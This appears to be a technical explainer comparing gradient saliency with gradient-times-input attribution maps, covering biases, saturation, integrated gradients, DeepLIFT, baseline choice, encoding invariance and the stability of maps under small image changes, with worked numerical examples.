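The condition on biases matters a great deal in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks with and without biases and measured the average relative difference between the product and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. They also recorded top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

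| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points and made the product and integrated gradients practically identical. With ordinary biases, the product was a very poor approximation to integrated gradients. Gupta and Arora saw the total track the logit in a close relative of VGG16, so the total can apparently track the logit even when the two maps disagree widely about individual pixels.

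Someone who wants a complete map from a single backward pass can therefore train a bias-free network, but this doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

### When the gradient is zero

Biases also make possible the best-known failure of both maps. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input,

$$S = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Changing $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But at $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 and the product is 2 × 0 = 0, so neither map shows that the input matters.

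This is called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so slightly increasing or decreasing it doesn't change the output. The plain gradient is still correct, because it only measures the effect of tiny changes. The product is justified as a comparison with a zero input, and here that comparison is wrong. Near $x = 2$ the network is the constant function 1, so the formula of Srinivas and Fleuret assigns the whole output to the outer constant.

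Multiplying the gradient by the input cannot restore information that the gradient lacks. If a pixel's gradient is zero, the product is zero whatever the pixel's value. Multiplying also doesn't help much when the gradient is close to zero. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the product is never larger in magnitude than the gradient.

Some saturation can be avoided by explaining the logit instead of the probability, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommended in 2016. In a two-class model, a logit difference of 10 gives a probability of about 0.99995, and the probability's slope with respect to that difference is less than 0.00005. Using the logit doesn't help with units that saturate deeper in the network.

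Redundant evidence produces the same effect. In the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues give a network equivalent to $S = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 1), either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so both gradients and both products are zero. Removing one input at a time also shows no effect, because the output falls only when both are removed.

### Two repairs and their costs

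Integrated gradients recovers the missing effect by averaging the slope along the whole path, including the part before the output flattens. For the one-input network, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope of 0.5 times the input of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. DeepLIFT gives the same score by comparing the ReLU's values at the two ends of the path. The ReLU's incoming sum goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the changes is 0.5. In the redundant network, both methods give each input a score of 0.5.

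Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also correct the scores in the example with a bias of −1. The unit is on only for the last third of the path from zero to (1, 0.5), so integrated gradients shrinks the scores of 2 and −0.5 to a third, about 0.67 and −0.17. These add up to the unit's output of 0.5. DeepLIFT gives the same scores.

The most obvious drawback of integrated gradients is the computation it requires. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. By completeness, the scores should add up to roughly the change in output. If they don't, the average needs more points.

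The method also needs an explicit baseline, and its scores depend on what the network does along the whole path, including on dim images unlike any in its training data. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this dependence on the path as a flaw. Their example has the output $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. At both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the slope for the first input is three times the slope for the second. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so the ranking of the inputs reverses. They prove that, in general, no map can be complete and depend only on the linear piece on which the image lies. A linear piece has one weight per input plus a constant, and a map with only one number per input cannot represent the constant separately.

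DeepLIFT is much cheaper, needing one backward pass once the baseline values are known, but its scores can depend on how someone has written the network down. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) that output is 1. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The product is consistent too, since equal functions have equal gradients, but its scores of 3 and −1 add up to 2. DeepLIFT also loses completeness when units multiply signals together, as Ancona and colleagues found with the gates of recurrent networks.

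Both repairs still give zero to any pixel that matches its baseline value, such as a black pixel with a black baseline, because they multiply by the difference between the two.

Even complete maps can divide the credit differently. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ needs no biases, and at (1, 3) its output is 1. The gradient is (1, 0) there and everywhere on the path from zero, so gradient times input and integrated gradients both give the first input all the credit, even though setting the second input to zero would reduce the output to 0. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

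## Why do the scores change when the same image is encoded differently?

Gradient times input depends on which tone has the value zero, so encoding the same picture differently can change the map even if the classifier treats the picture exactly as before. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) objected to this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They proposed a requirement called input invariance, under which a change of encoding that doesn't affect the model's behaviour shouldn't affect the map either. They tested shifts of the pixel values, which change the product but not the plain gradient. Rescaling the values, which also need not affect the model's behaviour, changes the plain gradient but not the product.

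### Shifting every pixel value

Suppose someone adds a constant $m_i$ to input value number $i$ in every image. A first-layer unit used to compute $w \cdot x + b$, its weighted sum plus its bias. Subtracting $w \cdot m$ from the bias cancels the shift:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Every first-layer unit has the same sum as before, so the logit is the same too. A tiny change to an input value also has the same effect as before, so the gradient is identical. The product gains an extra term:

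$$(x_i + m_i)\,g_i = x_i g_i + m_i g_i.$$

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST with a network of three fully connected layers, each with 1,024 ReLUs. They trained it on pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting the first-layer biases. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%. The two networks had identical gradient maps but different product maps. Both results follow from the algebra, so the experiment is more of an illustration than a test. Averaging the product over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not remove the difference.

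In the first encoding, the white ink of a digit has the value 1 and scores $g_i$, while the black background scores zero. In the second, the ink has the value 0 and scores zero, while the background scores $-g_i$. No fully black or white pixel has a nonzero score in both maps. Replacing $x_i$ with $1 - x_i$, which stores the digits as black ink on white paper, also gives the second map, because the gradient changes sign and $(1 - x_i)(-g_i) = (x_i - 1)\,g_i$.

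The earlier experiment with square and circular frames showed a similar switch, but its second encoding used a newly trained network that could have learned something different. Here the two networks give the same output for every picture.

A shift can also break completeness. At (1, 0.5), the scores for the earlier bias-free network $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ add up to its output of 1.5. Adding 1 to both inputs gives (2, 1.5), and the network adjusted for this shift is $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$. The output is still 1.5, and the output at zero is still 0, but the scores are now 4 and −1.5, which add up to 2.5.

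### A cat in the map

The shift can differ from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues used an image of a checkered box as $m$, the boxes appeared in the product's map of a digit. They then worked backwards from a map of their choice. To give pixel $i$ the score $\hat{s}_i$, one solves $(x_i + m_i)\,g_i = \hat{s}_i$ for the shift:

$$m_i = \frac{\hat{s}_i}{g_i} - x_i.$$

They used a hand-drawn cat for $\hat{s}$. They computed the shift for one digit and limited it to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The gradient-times-input map then showed a cat as part of the explanation, although the network's prediction had not changed. Without the limit, the map would have shown only the cat.

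Because the shift is limited to 0.3, the cat is fainter where the gradient is small. For example, a background pixel with value 0 and gradient 0.5 needs a shift of 0.2 to score 0.1. If the gradient were 0.05, the pixel would need a shift of 2, but the maximum shift of 0.3 gives a score of only 0.015.

To do this deliberately, someone needs control over both the image preparation and the model. A convolutional first layer uses the same biases at every position, so they can cancel a uniform shift, apart from effects at the image's borders, but not a pattern. The manipulator would need an extra layer to subtract the pattern. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in the map of a digit but might miss a similar distortion in a model for audio or language.

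Ordinary preprocessing can also introduce patterned shifts. Some image pipelines subtract the average training image pixel by pixel, which leaves a faint negative of that average in the input that multiplies the gradient.

### Rescaling has the opposite effect

Now suppose someone multiplies input value $i$ by a positive constant $c$ and divides its first-layer weights by $c$. The logit is again the same for every picture. One new unit of the input is worth $1/c$ old units, so the gradient becomes $g_i/c$, and the product is

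$$(c\,x_i)\,\frac{g_i}{c} = x_i g_i.$$

The plain gradient has changed and the product has not. A model with two inputs shows both cases.

| Encoding | Inputs | Model | Output | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.4 | $2x_1 + 3x_2$ | 2.8 | 2, 3 | 1.6, 1.2 |
| Both inputs lowered by 1 | −0.2, −0.6 | $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 5$ | 2.8 | 2, 3 | −0.4, −1.8 |
| First input halved | 0.4, 0.4 | $4x_1 + 3x_2$ | 2.8 | 4, 3 | 1.6, 1.2 |

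The shift makes both gradient-times-input scores negative and makes the second input's score larger in magnitude. Halving the first input reverses the order of the two inputs when they are ranked by gradient.

If input invariance is taken as a general requirement, then it rules out the plain gradient as well. Kindermans and colleagues nearly acknowledge this. They write that gradient maps may differ between networks with different weights, and rescaling changes the first-layer weights. But their experiments cover only shifts, which makes the gradient look more robust than it is. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had already argued that units should not matter in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. They call this Scale Invariance and justify it by noting that different inputs may have units that can't be compared.

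For photographs, the gradient's dependence on units is mostly harmless. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every gradient by 255, which doesn't change the ranking of the scores. Standardising ImageNet photographs divides red, green and blue by slightly different numbers, usually 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so the ranking hardly changes. The problem is serious for a model that takes both temperatures and pressures, because changing the unit of pressure can reorder the scores. For images, the dependence of gradient times input on the zero point is a bigger practical problem than the gradient's dependence on units.

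Standardising combines a shift with a rescaling, and only the shift affects the product. For a red value $x$ between 0 and 1 with gradient $g$, the product after standardising is

$$\frac{x - 0.485}{0.229} \times 0.229\,g = (x - 0.485)\,g.$$

This is the original gradient times the pixel's distance from the mean.

### Subtracting a baseline that moves with the data

The last formula suggests a remedy, which is to multiply the gradient by the difference between the input and a stated baseline $b$:

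$$(x_i - b_i)\,g_i.$$

Shifting both the images and the baseline by $m$ leaves the difference between them unchanged. Multiplying both by $c$ multiplies that difference by $c$ but divides the gradient by $c$, so the product of the two stays the same.

Temperature scales are the standard example. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.9 per degree Celsius and the input is 20 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same input is 68 °F and the gradient falls to 0.5, so gradient times input rises from 18 to 34. Multiplying the gradient by the input's difference from a baseline of 10 °C (50 °F) gives the same score on both scales, since 10 × 0.9 and 18 × 0.5 both equal 9.

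Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this property Affine Scale Invariance and list it as desirable in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) study methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, where no input value reverses direction. They show that integrated gradients is the only such method that has this property and also gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

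Unlike input invariance, Affine Scale Invariance requires the baseline to change along with the data, which explains much of the disagreement. Kindermans and colleagues kept the baseline at zero in both encodings, and integrated gradients failed their test. The method would have passed if they had moved the baseline from 0 to −1 along with the pixel values.

The scores did stay the same with a second baseline, a black image in which every pixel has the smallest value in the dataset. That value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the difference between image and baseline doesn't change. This baseline fails when the shift varies between pixels, because the baseline has the same value at every pixel. For example, a shift might add nothing to one black background pixel and 0.3 to another. If the smallest value in the dataset is still 0, the second pixel is now 0.3 above the baseline,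 and its score changes from zero to 0.3 times its gradient. If the black image were shifted in the same way as the photographs, it would have the values 0 and 0.3 at these pixels, and both scores would stay at zero.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, replied to Kindermans and colleagues along these lines, arguing that a zero baseline "lacks fairness" if it stays fixed while the images shift. Tan showed that shifting the baseline by the same uniform amount restored the original map, but reported that adding the same cross to the baseline did not restore it after a cross-shaped shift. The algebra contradicts that second result, because if the biases cancel the pattern, every point between the shifted baseline and the shifted image has the same gradient as its counterpart in the old encoding, so the map has to be the same. Tan's explanation relies on the network's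 uncertainty about flat images, in which all pixels have the same value, and a flat baseline is no longer flat after a cross is added.

Normalising the data can have the same effect as using an explicit baseline. Subtracting each pixel's training average removes both uniform and patterned shifts, because the average shifts with the data, but subtracting one average per colour channel removes only uniform ones. Kindermans and colleagues mention normalisation as a partial remedy but warn that it works only when it counters the exact transformation applied.

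A moving baseline does not restore completeness, because the method still uses the slope at the image for the whole distance from the baseline. In Sun and Sundararajan's example, a firm's spending is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. When all three rise, spending grows by 86, but the three scores add up to 130.5.

### Is the zero point part of the question?

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that a contribution is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. Even in a linear model without a constant, the score $w_i x_i$ is correct only for a baseline of zero, and the general form is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. On this view, a map changes with the zero point because it then measures contributions relative to a different baseline.

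They illustrated this with a network that takes a map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global mean temperature with natural year-to-year variability removed. The network predicted 15.4 °C for a simulated map of 2022. They explained this prediction with integrated gradients and a related method, using four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|
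| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C |

With the zero baseline, the scores were concentrated in the tropics and subtropics, which keep the planet well above freezing. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the Himalayas and the Southern Ocean were among the most important regions, though neither stood out with the zero baseline. A climate scientist would usually want to compare 2022 with 1850–1880, but gradient times input always uses the zero baseline. If the maps were in kelvin, that baseline would be a planet at absolute zero rather than at 0°C.

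This reply works well for the uniform shift on MNIST. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so both product maps are valid, but the first is relative to a black image and the second to a white one.

The cat is a harder case. An all-zero input in the shifted encoding corresponds to $-m$ in the original one, and without the limit on the shift this is

$$-m_i = x_i - \frac{\hat{s}_i}{g_i},$$

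the digit with a distorted cat subtracted from it. The map correctly estimates each pixel's contribution relative to that strange picture, which nobody would knowingly choose as a reference. In effect, the manipulation hides the cat in the baseline, and anyone who had to display the baseline next to the map would give the trick away.

The reply therefore works only if people state their baselines. Mamalakis and colleagues wrote that geoscience studies typically did not discuss the baseline. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for this reason, arguing that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. The baseline is especially easy to leave out with gradient times input, because the user never has to enter one. Higgs and colleagues point out that in the Lorenz system, the default baseline of zero in the original coordinates is a state that the system never visits.

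Even when a method states its baseline, someone has to choose it. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) calls this arbitrary choice the biggest issue with integrated gradients and related methods, and proposes using the most probable point near the input. Tan would use the input for which the network is most uncertain between the classes. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) choose a separate baseline for each input, on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. The most uncertain input and the decision boundary are both defined by the network's output, so they move with the data when the encoding shifts.

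There is still little evidence that these choices give better maps. Morasso and colleagues used only synthetic data. In Tan's own deletion test of integrated gradients on MNIST, higher scores are better. On a fully connected network, the flat baseline that made the network most uncertain scored 0.277, compared with 0.272 for a zero baseline. On a convolutional network, the scores were 0.542 and 0.531. Letting the baseline vary from pixel to pixel raised the score to 0.321 on the fully connected network but lowered it to 0.511 on the convolutional one.

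Deng and colleagues object to constant baselines in general, because they give too much weight to features far from the baseline and too little to those close to it. They recommend a baseline from which all features differ by similar amounts. If $x_i - b_i$ equalled the same constant $d$ for every $i$, the score would be $d\,g_i$, which is the plain gradient map multiplied by $d$.

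## How does the multiplication change stability under small image changes?

Stability concerns how much the product changes when the picture changes slightly, too little to affect the prediction. The encoding is held fixed, since a new encoding can change the product even when the picture stays the same. A slight change to the picture can change the product through the gradient, through the pixel values that multiply it, or through both.

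### Two sources of change

Suppose the image changes from $x$ to $x + d$. The gradient map changes by $\Delta g = g(x+d) - g(x)$. The product for pixel $i$ goes from $x_i\,g_i(x)$ to $(x_i + d_i)\,g_i(x+d)$, so it changes by

$$x_i\,\Delta g_i + d_i\,g_i(x+d).$$

The first term is the change in the gradient, weighted by the pixel's value. The second term, which plain gradient saliency doesn't have, comes from the change in the pixel itself and remains even if the gradient stays the same.

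For a smooth model, calculus gives the same two parts for very small changes. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is how fast the gradient for input $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. The Jacobian of a map is the table that converts a tiny image change into the resulting change in the map:

$$J_{\text{gradient}} = H, \qquad J_{\text{product}} = \text{diag}(g) + \text{diag}(x)\,H.$$

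Here $\text{diag}(g)$ multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's own gradient, and $\text{diag}(x)$ multiplies each row of $H$ by a pixel value.

A small image change can alter both the gradient and the input that multiplies it, and the two effects on the product can add up or cancel. For $S = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), raising both inputs by 0.01 changes the gradient by 1% and the products by about 2%. Raising the first input by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 also changes the gradient by 1% of its length, but both products fall only from 1 to 0.9999.

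Integrated gradients has a similar two-part limit. Suppose the model's gradient never changes more than $L$ times as much as the image, the derivative for pixel $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, and the pixel's values span a range of width $r$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves that the pixel's score then changes at most $M + Lr/2$ times as much as the image. If the range includes zero, the same reasoning gives $M + Lr$ for the product. The second term is half as large for integrated gradients because each point on the path from the baseline moves only a fraction as far as the image does, and that fraction averages one half over the path. The guarantee does not extend to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump.

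### Within a linear piece and across a boundary

In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the logit is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient map stays the same as long as no unit switches on or off. Each product still changes by $d_i g_i$, where $d_i$ is the change in pixel $i$ and $g_i$ is its gradient. A pixel that goes from 0.50 to 0.51 changes its score by 2%, whatever its gradient. By the usual definition, this makes the product less stable than the gradient, but in a linear model the change is correct because a slightly brighter pixel adds slightly more to the output or subtracts slightly more from it.

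When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps, however small the change to the image. Multiplying by the input scales that jump by the pixel's value, which shrinks it if the value is below 1 in size and enlarges it if the value is above 1. If pixels are scaled to between 0 and 1, the multiplication never enlarges the jump. Standardised ImageNet values exceed 2 in size at black and white, so the jump more than doubles there.

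The multiplication also scales the rest of the map. If every pixel had the value 0.1, the jump and all the other scores would shrink tenfold, and the map would look as unstable as before. Multiplication makes the map steadier relative to its own size only if the jump occurs at pixels with smaller values than those with most of the score.

### The same jump on a dark pixel and a bright one

A model with two pixels shows how much this matters:

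$$S = 0.2x_1 - 0.6x_2 + \text{ReLU}(0.05x_1 + 1.2x_2 - b).$$

The gradient is (0.2, −0.6) while the ReLU is off and (0.25, 0.6) while it is on. For the image (0.9, 0.1) with $b = 0.17$, the unit's incoming sum is −0.005, so the ReLU is off. Brightening both pixels by 0.01 raises the sum to 0.0075 and switches the ReLU on. The logit rises only from 0.12 to 0.1235, but the gradient changes by (0.05, 1.2). The length of that change is 1.20, or 190% of the old gradient's length of 0.63.

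The gradient times input map goes from (0.18, −0.06) to about (0.23, 0.07). This change has length 0.135, which is 71% of the old map's length. The gradient's large jump is at the second pixel, and multiplying by that pixel's value of only about 0.1 makes the jump much smaller. The change in pixel values adds just (0.0025, 0.006).

Now take the image (0.1, 0.9) and set $b$ to 1.09, so the unit is again about to switch. The same step changes the gradient by the same amount as before. The product goes from (0.02, −0.54) to about (0.03, 0.55), a change of 1.09, or 201%.

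The last column of the table shows the same calculation with standardised values, using the mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.25 from the example with the balls. Each figure is the change in the map as a percentage of the map's length before the step.

| Image | Gradient | Product, values 0 to 1 | Product, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 190% | 71% | 188% |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 190% | 201% | 192% |

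The product looks much steadier than the gradient in only one of the four cases, where the gradient jumps at a dark pixel and the encoding puts black at zero. After standardising, the dark pixel is as far from zero as the bright one, so multiplying by the input barely damps the jump. The model behaves the same in both encodings.

This kind of damping is impossible for some functions. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* shows that the product also jumps in the earlier example of the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The inputs are equal at the point where the gradient switches from one to the other, so the multiplication scales both scores by the same number and the relative jump stays the same.

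### When is a jump an error?

The gradient's jump in the example is accurate, because brightening the second pixel slightly would lower the logit before the step and raise it after.

The product's jump is harder to defend if the scores are meant to measure each pixel's contribution relative to zero. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so a tiny change to the image can only slightly alter the effect of setting a pixel to zero. In the first image, the second pixel lowers the logit by 0.06 before the step and by 0.0585 after it. The product matches this effect before the step, at −0.06, but has the wrong sign after it, at +0.066. In the second image, the true effect goes from −0.54 to −0.5385, while the product goes from −0.54 to +0.546.

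The error arises because, after the step, the unit is on at the image but off for most of the way from the image to zero. On a dark pixel the error is small in absolute terms, so the first map looks fairly stable even though one of its two scores has changed sign.

There is some disagreement about how stable an explanation should be when the model is not. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) says that this depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones. But someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

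Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change when the model's internal behaviour changes, even if the predicted class does not. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and moved some of the points slightly. The network still put the moved points in the same class, but some of their internal representations resembled those of the other class. On this view, it is appropriate for the gradient to jump when a unit switches on or off.

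### Why the gradients of deep networks jump

The toy model has only one unit that can switch, whereas a deep network has thousands or millions. Smilkov and colleagues plotted the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along a short line between an image and a copy with added random noise (standard deviation 0.01). A person could not tell the two images apart, and the network classified every image on the line correctly. Yet the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the entire gradient.

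They conjectured that these fluctuations cause much of the visual noise in gradient maps. Training rewards correct outputs but does not specifically encourage derivatives to vary smoothly. The plot covers one pixel of one image, so it illustrates the idea but does not show how common the problem is.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* why gradients become less stable with depth. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. They assume that each input activates half the units in a layer, and that two different inputs both activate a quarter of the units. Half of the units active for one input are then also active for the other. Over $L$ layers, the inputs share only $1/2^L$ of their active paths, and the correlation between their gradients is also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for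 ten layers.

The gradient of a 24-layer network with a single input, computed at 256 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, looked like white noise. Even gradients at neighbouring values had almost no resemblance. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, reduce this effect considerably. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation between gradients falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

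This analysis covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. The analysis makes jumps in deep networks unsurprising but does not measure their size in a trained classifier.

Max-pooling is another source of irregular gradients. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the backward pass sends the window's whole gradient to that value's position. A tiny change in the image can make a neighbouring value the largest, which moves the gradient there, as with $\max(x_1, x_2)$. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced fine checkerboard patterns in the gradients of ResNet50 largely to max-pooling. They found similar irregularities in an untrained network, so training alone does not explain them.

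Muzellec and colleagues then removed the finest detail from the gradients. The filtered gradients predicted the network's response to small image changes almost as well as the originals. This supports the view that much of the fine detail is noise. However, they studied variation within a map, not differences between the maps of similar images.

### What curvature predicts

Several papers describe the problem in terms of curvature. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) considers the surface of all images with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes quickly where the surface bends sharply. For a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

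"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" replaces the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version whose sharpness depends on a parameter $\beta$. The paper proves that the gradient's direction then changes by at most a constant times $\beta$ times the distance travelled along a surface of constant output. A smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder function and a tighter limit. The analysis helps to explain the paper's attack, in which barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog gave it the attribution map of a cat while the output stayed almost the same. The attack worked on both the gradient and gradient times input.

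*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that within a small distance $\delta$ of the image, the gradient changes by at most about $\delta$ times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a limit based on the combined size of all the Hessian's entries instead of this eigenvalue.

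Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyze a model with a single smooth unit and derive an upper limit on how much each saliency map can change per unit of change in the input. For the gradient, the limit is the unit's maximum curvature times the squared length of its weight vector. For integrated gradients, it is half that value times the distance from the baseline, plus a term for the unit's slope. Because a single unit is much simpler than a deep network, they use the result mainly to motivate changes to how networks are trained.

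Measurements on a real network suggest that the curvature can be very high. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, define normalised curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. Multiplying this by the length of an image change gives an approximate upper limit on the relative change in the gradient. An ordinary 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, had an average normalised curvature of about 271, so an image change of length 0.001 could alter the gradient by up to about 27%. An image change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, alters each value by about 0.00002, far less than one step of ordinary 256-level brightness.

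Penalising both curvature and gradient size during training reduced normalised curvature to about 25 with almost no loss of accuracy. In the tests, low-curvature networks had gradients about ten times as stable as the ordinary network's. These were gradients of the training loss, so the exact figures may not hold for gradients of the logit.

### Why raw stability scores need normalising

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the local Lipschitz estimate to measure the stability of an attribution map $f$:

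$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|},$$

where $x'$ ranges over the neighbourhood of $x$. They describe the estimate as "unitless" and use it to compare methods, including gradient saliency and gradient times input. But it is only unitless if the map has the same units as the image. The gradient is measured in logit per unit of input and the product in logit, so their estimates have different units.

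This makes the comparison depend on how pixel values are encoded. Rescaling them from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the estimate for the gradient by 65,025 (255 squared), but divides the estimate for gradient times input by only 255. The next table gives the ratio for the single step in each two-pixel example.

| Image | Encoding | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 to 1 | 84.9 | 9.5 |
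| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 to 255 | 0.0013 | 0.037 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0 to 1 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0 to 255 | 0.0013 | 0.30 |

The product appears more stable for both images in the first encoding, and the gradient appears more stable for both in the second. The percentages given earlier do not change with this rescaling. By that measure, the product is more stable for the first image and the gradient is slightly more stable for the second.

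Srinivas and colleagues found a similar reversal when comparing models. A network trained with a penalty on gradient size had a smaller Hessian than one trained for low curvature (777 compared with 1,144). Its gradients were also much smaller, and dividing the Hessian by gradient length gave this network the higher curvature (89 compared with 70).

A simple remedy is to divide each map by its length before measuring the change, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) and *FRInGe* (2026) do. In the two-pixel model, normalised maps can differ by at most 2. The normalised gradient changes by about 1.9 for both images, while the normalised product changes by 0.6 for the first and 2.0 for the second.

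Normalising also removes changes in the overall strength of a map. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming the whole picture by 10% doesn't change the gradient but shrinks every gradient-times-input score by 10%, and normalising removes that change. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also compares maps of equal length. It avoids dividing by the largest score because that makes the result too sensitive to outliers.

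Agarwal and colleagues instead compare the percentage change in each score with the percentage change in its input value. Within a linear piece, a gradient-times-input score changes by the same percentage as its pixel, so the ratio of the two changes is 1. The gradient is constant there, so its ratio is 0. If black is encoded as 0, the method would have to divide by zero for black pixels.

Taking absolute values can reverse the comparison again. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes the absolute value of every score and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before applying its evaluation metrics. Taking the absolute value removes changes of sign, which make up most of the jump in the two-pixel model, where the second gradient goes from −0.6 to 0.6. Without the signs, the gradient map changes by 8% of its length, and the product changes by 25% for the first image and 2% for the second.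 The gradient is then more stable for the first image and the product is more stable for the second, the opposite of the result with signs.

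## Which map has proved more stable in experiments?

Experiments that compare the change in a map with the change in the input have found little difference in stability between the two maps. Gradient times input usually looks less stable when the change in the map is compared with the change in the model's output. The most detailed numbers come from customer and patient records, which don't have the dark backgrounds or edges found in images. Both maps do badly on photographs, though the evidence there is less detailed.

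### Early measurements on handwritten digits

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the stability of both maps and five other methods in 2018. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they searched for the altered copy within 0.1 of the original that gave the largest local Lipschitz estimate. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each try from the results of earlier ones, and allowed 200 tries per digit for the gradient-based methods.

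The maps from all seven methods changed considerably. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the image, was the least stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute this to LIME scoring whole patches of pixels at once. Its true score may be even worse, because a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, and LIME's search was limited to 40 tries because the method is slow.

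The paper shows the results for gradient saliency and gradient times input in a chart, but its text does not rank them. A ranking would mean little anyway, because the raw estimates for the two maps have different units.

For large photographs, the search took too much computation to repeat many times. In one example, a classifier gave a picture of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an altered copy 0.7307. The two pictures looked almost identical, but their gradient saliency maps were very different.

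### Change relative to the input, the hidden layers or the output

Agarwal and colleagues replaced the raw ratio with three relative ones, two of which take the model's behaviour into account. Each divides the percentage change in the map by a different quantity. Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input, relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the values inside the network, and relative output stability uses the change in the logits. Each measure takes the largest ratio among slightly altered copies of the input that keep the same predicted class. Despite the names, a higher score means a less stable map.

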